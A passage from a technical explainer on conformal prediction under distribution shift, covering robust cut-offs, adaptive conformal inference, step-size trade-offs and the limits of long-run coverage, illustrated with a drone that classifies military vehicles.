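An additive loss of coverage is most serious when alpha is small. At alpha = 0.01, losing four percentage points raises the miss rate from 1% to 5%. For independent cases, Barber and colleagues also prove a multiplicative bound. If each calibration image comes from today's distribution with probability 0.95 and from any other source otherwise, the miss rate is at most 0.01/0.95, or 1.05%. This bound suits an archive with a few obsolete or mislabelled images. It does not apply if the theatre contains a vehicle that the archive lacks, because the archive is then not a mixture of that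 form.

### Tests on simulated and real drift

Barber and colleagues tested a factor of 0.99 with a coverage target of 90%. They used full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer instead of setting calibration data aside. In the simulations, which had 2,000 time points, the linear relation between inputs and outcome stayed fixed, changed abruptly twice or drifted steadily. The electricity data covered transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. A third method also gave recent data more weight when fitting the model.

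| Average coverage | No weights | Weighted cut-off | Weighted cut-off and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no change | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Simulation, two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation, steady drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Shuffling the electricity data removed the drift, and the unweighted method then reached its target coverage, which suggests that drift caused the shortfall. Weighting the cut-off alone widened the intervals, by 14% after the sudden changes. Weighting the model too made them 31% narrower than with no weights, because the model was more accurate. Retraining on recent data may therefore help the drone more than improving the cut-off.

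In these tests the true answer arrived after every prediction, so the weights always had fresh data to favour. The method did less well in a test without fresh data, which used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 counties elsewhere. Weights based on how similar the counties' populations were in 2016 raised coverage from 74% to 82%, and to 84% with a weighted model, still short of the 90% target. A drone that moves to a new front without new labels is closer to this case than to the electricity data.

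### Enlarging the sets for the worst case

Developers can choose a radius, the largest change they want to withstand, and raise the cut-off until the prediction sets keep the desired coverage under every distribution within that radius, instead of accepting a loss of coverage. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) do this for f-divergences in *Robust Validation*. An f-divergence is the average, over the old distribution, of f applied to the likelihood ratio, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For example, the chi-square divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)²/2.

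The worst-case cut-off is provably an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, taken at a level above 1 − alpha that depends on alpha, f and the radius but not on the data. Suppose a cut-off covers a share β of the old cases. Within the radius, coverage falls furthest when all covered cases become rarer by one common factor and all missed cases become more common by another, so the calculation involves only two outcomes, covered and missed. For a chi-square radius r, the lowest possible coverage is β − √(2rβ(1 − β)), and the method uses the β that makes this equal to 1 − alpha.

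This protection requires more calibration data than correcting for a known change. In the earlier example, where woods rose from 10% to 50% of the images, the chi-square divergence is 0.89. A cut-off that protects against every change of that size must cover 99.5% of the calibration distribution, and a finite cut-off at that level requires at least 196 calibration images. With 100 images, every prediction set lists all four labels, whereas likelihood-ratio weights gave a finite cut-off.

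### What each measure admits

A chi-square radius allows the mix of cases to change but rules out kinds of case that calibration could not produce. If the archive has no thermal images, the divergence is infinite even when only one new image in a thousand is thermal. A total variation radius allows new kinds of input, and the correction adds the radius to the coverage level. With 99 calibration images, alpha = 0.1 and a radius of 0.05, the cut-off moves from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. With a radius of 0.1 or more, the corrected level reaches 100%, so the sets must list every label.

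Total variation distance does not depend on how far each case moves, so even a small physical change can produce a large distance. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, simulated a robot arm that picks up a box from a random spot in a square 20 cm wide, then moved the square 1 cm along each axis for deployment. The squares overlap by about 90%, so the total variation distance between the distributions of starting positions is about 0.1, although no box needs to move more than about 1.4 cm.

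Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, handle both kinds of change with two parameters. Every score may move by up to a local amount e, and a share r of the cases may then change without limit. In the worst case, every score rises by e and a share r of them move from below the cut-off to above it. If e is zero, this measure of change reduces to total variation. If r is zero, it becomes the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the furthest any case has to move.

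| Measure | Worst-case cut-off, before the small-sample correction | Changes within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, radius r | Quantile at the level β where β − √(2rβ(1 − β)) = 1 − alpha | Old kinds of case in new proportions |
| Total variation, radius r | Quantile at 1 − alpha + r | A share r of cases becomes anything at all |
| ∞-Wasserstein, radius e | Quantile at 1 − alpha, plus e | Every score moves by up to e |
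| Lévy-Prokhorov, radii e and r | Quantile at 1 − alpha + r, plus e | Both of the last two |

In the drone example, suppose haze can raise any score by up to 0.03 and new decoys can replace up to 4% of vehicles. The cut-off is then the 94th smallest score plus 0.03. If that score is 0.88, the cut-off is 0.91, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.09. The image that gave {tank, decoy} at the original cut-off of 0.82 now gives {tank, decoy, truck}.

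The parameters are harder to set for images than for scores. To allow for a given amount of pixel noise, developers need to know how fast the score can change with the image. Aolaritei and colleagues found that a guaranteed upper bound on this rate was too loose to be useful, so they set the rate to 2 by hand. With that value, their sets kept 90% coverage on handwritten digits and on ImageNet with added noise and up to 5% wrong labels, while ordinary conformal sets lost more coverage as the noise and label errors increased. These results support the method in practice, but setting the rate by hand doesn't prove that coverage will hold when the images are noisy.

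They also tested it on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The smallest sets that reached 90% coverage contained about seven of 182 classes. To find these sets, the team tried many pairs of parameters and measured coverage on labelled photographs from the new locations. A deployed drone would not have such photographs. The team leaves estimating the parameters automatically to future work.

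### Where the radius comes from

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody knows in advance how much wartime data will change. An opponent controls part of that change, for example by building better decoys, and it can be larger than last year's drift.

Cauchois and colleagues estimate a radius from the calibration data alone, on the idea that future data may differ from the calibration data as much as parts of it differ from each other. They search for large groups of inputs with unusually high scores, raise the cut-off until it covers the worst group at the target rate, and work out the corresponding radius. For the drone, this might mean raising the cut-off until it covers 90% of vehicles in woods. On re-collected versions of two image benchmarks, ordinary sets covered 88% against a target of 95% on CIFAR-10, and 80% against a target of 90% on ImageNet. The robust sets covered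 more without being much larger.

The team calls this approach heuristic, and good coverage does not show that the radius was right. In another test they fixed the chi-square radius at 0.01 and shifted nine datasets artificially. On five of them, average coverage exceeded the target even though the measured divergence, between 0.02 and 3.65, was larger than the radius. These shifts were probably much less harmful than the worst possible shifts of the same size. An opponent who designs decoys to fool the network may cause a shift much closer to the worst case.

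Measuring the radius requires labels from the new setting, because the score of a true label can't be computed without the label. Zhao and colleagues compared the scores of 800 robot runs from the original system with those of 800 from the shifted one. Anyone with 800 labelled cases from the new setting could recalibrate on them instead. Unlabelled images can show that a radius for labelled images is too small, since labelled images are at least as far apart as the images alone, but they can't show that it is large enough, as the decoys demonstrate.

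*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data to choose calibration weights that minimise a bound on the coverage gap, and reports much smaller gaps in several tests. Such methods can work when the change has a helpful structure, but not for every change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies sets that must cover each label separately. It proves that two deployments can have the same old labelled data and the same new images but need different cut-offs. A method without new labels can't distinguish the two deployments, so its sets must be larger than necessary in one of them.

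They also calculate how many new labels are enough to solve the problem. For the drone's four labels, with 90% coverage of each and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 49 new examples of each type to give finite cut-offs for all of them. Halving the error in the cut-offs takes about four times as many labels. Their impossibility result no longer applies if developers assume a radius, which limits how far the new distribution can be from the old one.

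The best reply to the objection is that a stated radius is an assumption testers can inspect. Zhao and colleagues list theirs as a numbered assumption, and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also makes the bound explicit. For the drone, a total variation radius of 0.05 means that the guarantee may fail if more than 5% of vehicles are of a kind missing from the calibration set. Testers can compare that figure with intelligence on enemy decoys, or stage a trial with inflatable tanks and measure how much the scores change.

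Developers can also calculate coverage for several radii instead of committing to one. With 99 calibration images and the 95th smallest score as the cut-off, coverage is at least 95% if nothing changes, 90% if the total variation distance is 0.05, and 75% if it is 0.2. A commander can use these figures to see how much change the drone tolerates before its guaranteed coverage becomes unacceptable. But to find out how much change has already happened, the unit needs to learn the outcomes of some of its predictions.

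## Adjusting the error level after each outcome

If the unit learns after each prediction set whether it contained the true label, it can correct the cut-off without knowing how the data have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the standard rule, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. ACI lowers the working error level after a set misses the true label, which makes the next sets larger, and raises it after a set contains the label. Its long-run coverage guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses.

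### The update rule

The drone starts with a working level alpha_1, usually equal to the target alpha. For each image t, it takes the following steps.

1. Compute the cut-off in the usual way, but with alpha_t in place of alpha. With 99 calibration images, this is the score at position (1 − alpha_t) × 100, rounded up.
2. Issue the prediction set and find out whether it covered. Set err_t to 1 after a miss and to 0 otherwise.
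3. Update the working level:

alpha_(t+1) = alpha_t + gamma(alpha − err_t)

The step size gamma controls how far one outcome moves the level. With alpha = 0.1 and gamma = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a covered case raises it by 0.0005. Nine covered cases cancel one miss, so the level holds steady only if one set in ten misses. After one miss, the cut-off moves from the 90th smallest calibration score to the 91st, and after three misses in a row it reaches the 92nd.

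The working level can leave the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set lists every label, and above 1 it is empty.

The update itself requires knowing only whether the prediction set contained the true label. Gibbs and Candès also refit the model and refresh the calibration scores as new cases arrive, both of which require the true labels themselves.

### Why the miss rate returns to its target

The proof is short and involves no probability model of the data.

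1. The working level never drops below −gamma. Whenever it is below 0, the set lists every label, so it covers and the level rises. The level can therefore fall only from 0 or above, and one step lowers it by less than gamma.
2. The working level never exceeds 1 + gamma. Above 1 the set is empty, so it misses and the level falls.
3. Adding up T updates gives alpha_(T+1) = alpha_1 + gamma(T × alpha − number of misses). The miss rate therefore differs from alpha by exactly (alpha_1 − alpha_(T+1)) / (T × gamma), and the first two steps limit how large this can be.

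The result is

|miss rate − alpha| ≤ (max(alpha_1, 1 − alpha_1) + gamma) / (T × gamma).

For the drone, with alpha = alpha_1 = 0.1 and gamma = 0.005, the bound is 0.905 / (0.005T), or 181/T. Below about 181 labelled cases, the bound is uninformative because two rates can't differ by more than one. Guaranteeing an error rate within five percentage points of the target takes about 3,620 labelled cases, or almost 35 years for a unit that confirms two vehicles a week. With gamma = 0.05, the bound is 19/T, and the same guarantee takes 380 cases.

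The bound is the same for too many misses as for too few, but too many matter more, and the same proof gives a tighter limit on the excess. The level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.005, so the number of misses exceeds 10% of the cases by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21. After 420 labelled cases, the miss rate is therefore at most 15%.

Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound can't improve much without assumptions about the starting level. For example, if the drone would need a working level of 0.01 to miss 10% of the time in the theatre, starting at 0.1 adds about 0.09/0.005 = 18 misses before the level settles, in a simplified version of the rule that averages out the randomness.

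### After a sudden change

Suppose the enemy introduces a decoy so convincing that the network gives the label "decoy" a probability near zero, and every set misses the true label even when the cut-off is the largest calibration score. If the drone now encounters only these decoys, the level falls by 0.0045 each time. It is 0.001 after 22 misses and −0.0035 after 23, so the 24th set lists all four labels. With the "+ 1" in the drone's position formula, the position passes the end of the calibration list after only 21 misses. With gamma = 0.05, the level falls below 0 after three misses.

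These counts assume the level is 0.1 when the change comes. If the drone has just covered 400 easy cases in a row, the level has risen to 0.3, and it then takes 67 misses to fall below 0.

Developers can avoid this extra delay by capping the level at 0.1. The cap can only lower the level, so the limit of 21 extra misses still holds. However, the sets may contain the true outcome more than 90% of the time and be larger than necessary.

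If the calibration scores stay fixed, the drone does not recover. Each set that includes every label contains the true one, so the error level rises by 0.0005. Once the level is back at 0, the cut-off is again the largest calibration score. The next set misses the true label, and nine more all-labels sets follow. Long-run coverage approaches 90%, but no set helps to identify a vehicle.

Fresh calibration scores solve this problem. Suppose the drone keeps the latest 99 scores, and every new score is higher than all the old ones. The cut-off reaches the new scores after ten misses if the working level is fixed at 0.1, and after seven with ACI. With a list of 1,250 scores, it takes 126 misses at the fixed level and 19 with ACI. ACI therefore lets developers keep a long list, which makes the cut-off more stable in quiet periods, with a much shorter delay when the data change.

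### What an all-labels set means to an operator

The proof works only if the system may output a set of every label, because that set must contain the correct one and so ends a run of misses. If developers limit sets to two labels so that operators always get a usable answer, the misses can continue indefinitely and the guarantee no longer holds.

The set {tank, truck, civilian car, decoy} counts as covered because it contains every label, but it rules nothing out. When recent misses have pushed the working level below 0, every image gets this set, even one with a probability of 0.99 for "tank", so the set gives no information about the vehicle in view. An operator should treat it as a sign that the classifier's answers are currently unreliable, and identify the vehicle by other means. If the rules allow an attack only when the set is {tank}, they forbid one when the set contains all four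 labels.

Such outputs can be common. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) tested ACI on forecasts of electricity demand in New South Wales, where an infinitely wide interval is the equivalent of a set containing every label. With a Transformer forecaster, ACI covered 89.9% of the values against a target of 90%, but at least one interval in ten was infinite.

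They also tried limiting the intervals to the largest score seen so far, which removes the guarantee. On forecasts of Amazon's share price, coverage was still between 88.4% and 89.8%. A limit can therefore work in practice, but an opponent might try to exploit it, and the share-price data did not test that.

After a run of easy images, the cut-off may also be so low that an ambiguous image gets an empty set of labels, which an operator could misread as an unknown type of vehicle. Developers can prevent this by always including the most probable label. This gives up the guarantee against covering too often but keeps the limit on extra misses.

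### Moving the cut-off directly

A variant skips the working level and adjusts the score cut-off q_t itself:

q_(t+1) = q_t + eta(err_t − alpha)

Here eta is the step size, measured in units of the score. A miss raises the cut-off and a covered case lowers it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that if the scores lie between 0 and B and the cut-off starts in that range, the miss rate is within (B + eta)/(eta × T) of alpha. The proof is the same as before, with the cut-off in place of the working level. The cut-off stays bounded because a value above B admits every label and is then lowered, while a value below 0 admits none and is then raised.

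The drone's scores are one minus a probability, so B = 1. With eta = 0.05, the bound is 21/T. Each miss adds 0.045 to the cut-off, so four misses in a row raise it from the earlier 0.82 to 1, and the set then includes all four labels.

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani show that ACI is a special case of this rule, applied to the rank of each score among past scores instead of the score itself. Applying the rule directly to the scores requires no stored calibration scores once it is running. It also avoids infinite intervals when the predicted quantity is a number, because each update moves the cut-off by a finite amount. This matters less for the drone, whose largest possible set has only four labels.

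### The step-size trade-off

A larger step size makes the error level adapt faster to changes in the data, but also makes it fluctuate more by chance. The last column of the table shows how much the true miss rate fluctuates when the data do not change. These values follow from an analysis in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2022), which assumes a very large calibration set and a small step size.

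| Step size gamma | Largest gap from target | Labels to come within 5 points | Misses in a row before an all-labels set | Standard deviation of true miss rate, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 181/T | 3,620 | 23 | 1.5 points |
| 0.01 | 91/T | 1,820 | 12 | 2.1 points |
| 0.05 | 19/T | 380 | 3 | 4.7 points |

The largest step size gives the best bound, but it also makes the error level fluctuate more, which makes the prediction sets larger on average. Zaffran and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed errors and a 1% target miss rate, a step size of gamma = 0.05 widens the average interval by 3.4% if the data distribution does not change.

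Larger steps also produce more infinite intervals. In simulations with about 50,000 predictions per setting, at most 0.06% of intervals were infinite with gamma = 0.01, compared with 1% to 6.2% with gamma = 0.05. Most of the infinite intervals at gamma = 0.05 were unnecessary, since the intervals at gamma = 0.01 missed the true value in only 6% to 23% of the same cases.

Adjusting the error level helps when errors persist from one case to the next. In one simulated series with persistent errors, a fixed level covered only 72.6% of 500 values, while ACI covered 90% with gamma = 0.01 and 92% with gamma = 0.05. The drone's errors might persist similarly during a week of fog.

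Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with a constant step size, the direct rule's coverage probability for the next case comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often, even with independent draws from one unchanging source. These extremes are very rare when the step is small. Steps that shrink at a suitable rate make coverage converge to the target if the distribution of scores stabilizes, but they also slow the response to later changes. If the step size is proportional to t^(−0.6), it is only 0.4% of its initial value after 10,000 labels, so the rule would adapt slowly to a new decoy that appeared then.

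Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this instability is unavoidable. If the drone had exactly the right cut-off and nothing changed, the number of misses over 10,000 cases would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 30. But ACI with gamma = 0.005 never allows more than 21 extra misses, so it has to offset chance misses by moving the cut-off away from its correct value.

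They show that any algorithm has this problem if it must bring the miss rate to its target faster than 1/√T on every possible sequence. Constant-step ACI does so at a rate of 1/T. At this rate, the average error in true coverage does not shrink to zero, even when the data do not change.

If a rate of 1/√T or slower is acceptable, an algorithm can track the correct cut-off about as well as ordinary split conformal prediction does. Gui and colleagues do this by using the ordinary cut-off unless the next outcome could push the total number of misses outside its permitted range, in which case they list either every label or none. This method suits a commander who expects long stable periods, but they leave open how to combine such a guarantee with good tracking of drifting data.

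Because the step size is hard to choose in advance, researchers developed algorithms that set it automatically. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023) implements several of them in the statistical language R.

### Coverage when the environment switches between states

The results so far limit the average over a sequence, not the chance of a miss at a given moment. To study that chance, Gibbs and Candès model the environment as a hidden Markov model. The environment moves between unobserved states, such as clear weather and fog, and the next state depends only on the current one. They make several further assumptions:

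- Given the sequence of states, the cases are independent, and each state has its own fixed distribution.
- The model and the calibration scores do not change over time.
- The rule has run long enough for the working level and the state to reach a stable joint distribution.
- Each state has an ideal working level between 0 and 1 that gives exactly the target miss rate.
- Changing the working level by some amount changes the miss rate in any state by at most L times as much.

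Let D be the average change in the ideal level from one case to the next. The average squared difference between the true miss rate and alpha is then at most

L(1 + gamma)D/gamma + L × gamma/2.

The first term comes from lagging behind changes and shrinks as gamma grows. The second comes from fluctuation and grows with gamma. The best balance is roughly gamma = √(2D), so an environment that changes four times as much needs steps twice as large.

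Suppose the drone's ideal level is 0.10 in clear weather and 0.05 in fog, and the weather changes once every 1,000 labelled cases on average. Then D = 0.00005, and the best step size is about 0.01. L must be at least 2, because in fog the miss rate has to rise from 0 to 10% as the level rises from 0 to 0.05. Even with L = 2 and the best step size, the bound allows a typical error of 14 percentage points, so the formula is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for certifying a drone.

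A second theorem bounds the probability that the average miss rate over T cases is far from alpha. Part of this bound applies even if the states cause no extra error. For a gap of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that part alone requires about 11,800 labelled cases, more than three times as many as the assumption-free bound requires. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that the assumption-free bound shrinks faster with T. The new bound's advantage is that it tightens as the changes get smaller.

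The assumptions also exclude some of the most dangerous changes. The decoy has no ideal error level, because every prediction set misses its true label unless the set lists all the labels. An opponent who watches the drone and changes tactics after its mistakes also violates the assumptions, because the next state then depends on more than the current one.

### Tests on stock prices and election results

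Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on two real datasets with a target coverage of 90% and gamma = 0.005. They chose this gamma because it kept the working level fairly stable but still let it adapt.

The first task was to predict the volatility of a stock, measured as the square of its daily return. Each day they refitted a standard volatility model to the previous 1,250 trading days (about five years) and computed the cut-off from the scores over the same period. They compared ACI with a method that kept the working level at 0.1, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. By chance alone, coverage in a window of that length would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

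The ACI paper displays results for four of the 12 stocks examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. On these four, ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance, while the fixed method's coverage strayed far from 90%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method failed during the 2008 financial crisis and ACI did not. Because of how they were chosen, the four stocks show how ACI copes with a large change, but not how often a fixed level fails. The paper reports that ACI also performed well on the other eight.

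ACI's coverage also depended on the choice of score. The main test divided each prediction error by the predicted volatility, which kept the scores on a similar scale in calm and turbulent markets. Without this division, coverage swung much further from 90%, although a larger step size partly corrected this. For the drone, ACI would have less to correct if the scores stayed on a similar scale in sun and fog.

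The second task was to predict Joe Biden's vote in 3,111 US counties in 2020 from demographic data and the 2016 result, using a method based on the one *The Washington Post* used on election night. The researchers ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and randomly within each zone. They began predicting after the first 500 counties, using all the counties already counted to fit the model and set the cut-off.

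The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply when the count moved to a new time zone. ACI's coverage stayed near 90% throughout, and its variation over windows of 300 counties was similar to what chance would produce. For the roughly 2,600 predictions, the theoretical bound allows average coverage to miss its target by seven percentage points, so ACI did much better than its worst case. However, the ordering was artificial, because real counties do not report strictly by time zone.

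In both tests the true answer arrived before the next prediction. This is often the case in robotics too, where researchers still use ACI. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the rule to control systems that can observe the true outcome at the next time step, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses it to allow for errors in a learned model's predictions of the future. But when a drone photographs a vehicle and flies on, the true label may arrive weeks later or never. Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem.

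## What a long-run coverage average does and does not promise

ACI's guarantee holds for any sequence of images, but it limits only the total number of misses. An algorithm can meet such a guarantee without reading any data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trivial algorithm that outputs the largest possible set for the first 90% of cases and the smallest for the rest.

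On the drone, the first 900 of 1,000 sets would list all four labels and the last 100 would be empty, so coverage would be exactly 90% whatever the images show. After T cases, the trivial algorithm's miss rate is within 1/T of the target, compared with 181/T for ACI with a step size of 0.005, so by this measure it is better than ACI. A version that issues one empty set in every ten stays close to the target throughout the campaign. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) had already described the same trick as "cheating" in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses it as a baseline for checking coverage measurements.

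ACI can end up behaving like this trivial algorithm. Bastani and colleagues ran ACI on scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 over 5,283 steps, so each score was higher than all the earlier ones. ACI gave the widest possible interval on most steps and missed whenever it gave a narrower one. Its intervals had an average width of 1.839 out of a maximum of 2, while the trivial algorithm's would have averaged 1.8. Bastani and colleagues' own method averaged 0.526. The sequence was artificial, but a convincing enough decoy has the same effect on a drone with fixed calibration scores.

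### Where the misses can fall

Even if the sets are informative, they may omit the true label on the images that matter most. Suppose the drone photographs 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are civilian cars. The cars carry loads under tarpaulins, so the network misclassifies them as trucks, and all 50 sets omit "civilian car". If the sets for 50 of the other 950 vehicles also omit the true label, overall coverage is 90%, but it is 94.7% for the other vehicles and zero for civilian cars.

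Suppose the sets for 700 of the other vehicles also omit "civilian car". An operator then sees 750 sets without that label, and 50 of them, or 6.7%, are for civilian cars. Civilian cars make up 5% of all the vehicles, so a vehicle is slightly more likely to be one if its set omits the label.

ACI does not necessarily correct this. Suppose the drone at first misses 95 of the other vehicles as well as the 50 cars, a miss rate of 14.5%. ACI then raises the cut-off for every image. If the cars' scores still exceed the new cut-off, the miss rate can return to 10% only through larger sets for tanks, trucks and decoys. The drone then misses 50 of these instead of 95, but it still misses all 50 cars.

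Misses can also cluster in one battle. Suppose the drone covers 900 easy images in a row and then misses 100 new decoys in a row. With a step size of 0.005, ACI's working level climbs from 0.1 to 0.55 during the quiet period and falls back to 0.1 during the battle, and the miss rate over all 1,000 images is exactly 10%. Capping the level at 0.1 would have stopped the misses after 23.

*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) proves a stronger result for its own method. Under certain conditions, at least nine covered cases follow every miss when alpha is 0.1. But if the next image can be anything, only a set with all four labels is certain to contain the correct one. Guaranteeing this result on arbitrary data therefore requires nine uninformative sets after every miss.

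### The argument against relying on an average

The argument that long-run coverage is too weak for high-stakes decisions has four premises:

1. A decision to attack concerns one vehicle at one moment.
2. To rely on a prediction set for that decision, a commander needs to know how likely this set is to contain the true label, given what the unit knows at the time.
3. Long-run coverage is compatible with any such probability, from 0 to 1.
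4. Later successes do not make up for an error. Covering nine tanks does not undo an attack on a civilian car.

The conclusion is that long-run coverage alone gives a commander no reason to trust a particular set.

The trivial algorithm proves the third premise, because it is certain to cover on nine images and miss on the tenth. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) also notes that ACI's long-run bound does not describe coverage at a single time step. The second premise is easier to dispute, because it may require something no method can provide.

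Srinivas (2025) points out in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that a guarantee for the next case on arbitrary data is subject to the same limit that Doula proved for a new sensor. To meet such a guarantee, the drone's sets would have to hold at least 3.6 of the four labels on average. Gui and colleagues likewise state that coverage at each moment requires assumptions about the data, while average coverage does not.

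No method can give a useful coverage guarantee for each individual input, even if the data distribution never changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider methods that promise 90% coverage for every input under every distribution. If no single input has a positive probability of recurring and the quantity being predicted is a number, such a method must give an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time, even when the data are simple enough for a short interval to work.

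Defenders of long-run coverage can add that auditors can check the average by counting the misses in a log of, say, 1,000 sets and their true labels. Auditors can't check whether a single set had a 90% chance of covering its label, because the outcome shows only whether it did.

This reply shows that a better guarantee for single cases needs assumptions, but not that an average is enough to justify an attack. A commander can still require other evidence about the vehicle. The point about audits is sound, but an auditor who only counted misses would approve the trivial algorithm. Counting the labels in each set would expose it, and counting misses by vehicle type would reveal the missing cars.

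### Stricter criteria

Researchers have proposed several criteria to rule out trivial solutions. The table applies them to the trivial algorithm, with its empty sets spread evenly over time, terrain and vehicle types, and to the drone that misses all 50 civilian cars. The drone's results hold if it uses one fixed cut-off, its images are independent draws from an unchanging source, and neither the share of cars nor the difficulty of classifying other vehicles varies by terrain.

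| Criterion | Trivial algorithm | Drone that misses every car |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run coverage | Passes | Passes |
| Low regret against fixed cut-offs | Fails | Passes |
| Coverage at each cut-off used | Fails | Passes |
| Coverage in every long window of time | Passes | Passes |
| Coverage in each terrain | Passes | Passes |
| Low training-conditional regret | Fails | Passes |
| Coverage for each true label | Passes | Fails |

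No criterion rejects both, so a buyer who wants to exclude both problems needs at least two of them.

### Why low regret does not ensure coverage

Regret is an algorithm's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In online conformal prediction, the choice is the cut-off, and the usual loss is the pinball loss. With a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 times the shortfall when the cut-off is below the true label's score, and 0.1 times the excess when it is above. Raising a fixed cut-off slightly therefore lowers the loss on each missed image by nine times as much as it raises the loss on each covered one, so the best fixed cut-off covers about nine images for every one it misses.

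The trivial algorithm has high regret even on very simple data. If every true label has a score of 0.5, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 has no loss. The trivial algorithm loses 0.05 on each all-labels set and 0.45 on each empty one, an average of 0.09 per image. Its regret is 90 after 1,000 images and grows in proportion to the number of images.

However, an algorithm with low regret may cover nothing. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) prove this in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* with an example for a 50% target. In a version for the drone's 90% target, the true labels' scores alternate between 0.4 and 0.8, and the algorithm's cut-offs alternate between 0.39 and 0.79. The algorithm misses every image, but only by 0.01, so its total loss over 1,000 images is 9. The best fixed cut-off, 0.8, covers every image but is 0.4 too high on half of them, so its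 total loss is 20, which is higher than the algorithm's.

This can happen because the pinball loss grows with the distance between the cut-off and the score, so near misses add little loss. The algorithm can also move its cut-off, while regret compares it only with fixed cut-offs.

Ramalingam and colleagues also show that low regret does ensure coverage if the data are independent draws from one unchanging source, the algorithm sets its cut-off without using the new image, and the scores are reasonably spread out. If the cut-off can depend on the image, such as on its terrain, low regret no longer guarantees coverage, even when the source never changes. As Bhatnagar and colleagues note, researchers therefore have to prove regret and coverage bounds separately for each algorithm.

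A stronger measure, swap regret, restores the connection between regret and coverage. It groups the images by the cut-off the algorithm used and compares the loss in each group with the loss from the best single replacement cut-off. In the example, replacing 0.39 with 0.4 and 0.79 with 0.8 would reduce the loss to zero, so swap regret is high. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret is essentially equivalent to threshold-calibrated coverage, which means 90% coverage at each cut-off the algorithm uses. The trivial algorithm fails this test because it covers all of the images at its highest cut-off and none at its lowest.

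The equivalence also requires spread-out scores. If most true labels have nearly the same score, any cut-off covers almost all of them or almost none. This is a realistic problem, since 87% of the search-and-rescue robot's calibration scores were almost exactly at the maximum. Bastani and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the scores, which satisfies the condition but might give two identical images different sets.

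Srinivas measures usefulness more directly, by comparing the size of an algorithm's intervals with that of the best fixed interval in hindsight. On exchangeable data, an algorithm can match the best interval's size and come close to its coverage target. On arbitrary data, keeping intervals small leads to more misses. For example, if the answers lie between 0 and 1, the smallest width of interest is 0.001, and the algorithm's intervals may be up to five times as long as the best one, then the number of misses can rise to about log(1000)/log(5) ≈ 4.3 times the target, up to a constant factor. Srinivas proves that no algorithm can do substantially better on every sequence.

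### Coverage in every window

Another criterion requires coverage to stay near its target in every stretch of time. Bhatnagar and colleagues measured this on 4,227 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, each with 120 test days. With one of the forecasting models, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 89.6% of the values, against a target of 90%. But in the worst 20-day window of each series, coverage was off by an average of 29 percentage points. Coverage can exceed a 90% target by at most 10 points, so an error this large means too many misses, roughly eight in 20 days instead of two. Chance explains part of the error, because 20 days is a short window. The method Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed reduced the error to 24 points, although its overall coverage was slightly lower, at 87.5%.

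No method can keep coverage close to 90% in every window on arbitrary data, because a window can be as short as one image. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee, mainly on the conditions that the scores are dense enough around the correct cut-off and that the correct cut-off varies little within the window. Even then, one part of the error shrinks at best with the fourth root of the window's length, so halving that part takes at least 16 times as many images.

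ACI with its working level capped at 0.1 gives a cruder limit without any such conditions. The level stays between minus gamma and 0.1, so the argument that limits extra misses over a whole campaign also applies to any part of it. In any window, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the images by at most 21 with gamma = 0.005, and by at most three with gamma = 0.05. In a battle with 100 images, the drone would therefore miss at most 31 with the smaller gamma and 13 with the larger. The limit still depends on allowing sets that list every label.

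### Coverage within groups

A unit might want 90% coverage separately in woods, in open ground, in fog and at night. If the groups don't overlap, it can run a separate copy of ACI for each. Overlapping groups are harder, because an image taken in foggy woods would need to follow two cut-offs at once. Ramalingam and colleagues extend the direct update rule to this case:

1. Keep one number for each group, starting at zero.
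2. For a new image, add up the numbers of all the groups it belongs to, and use the sum as the cut-off.
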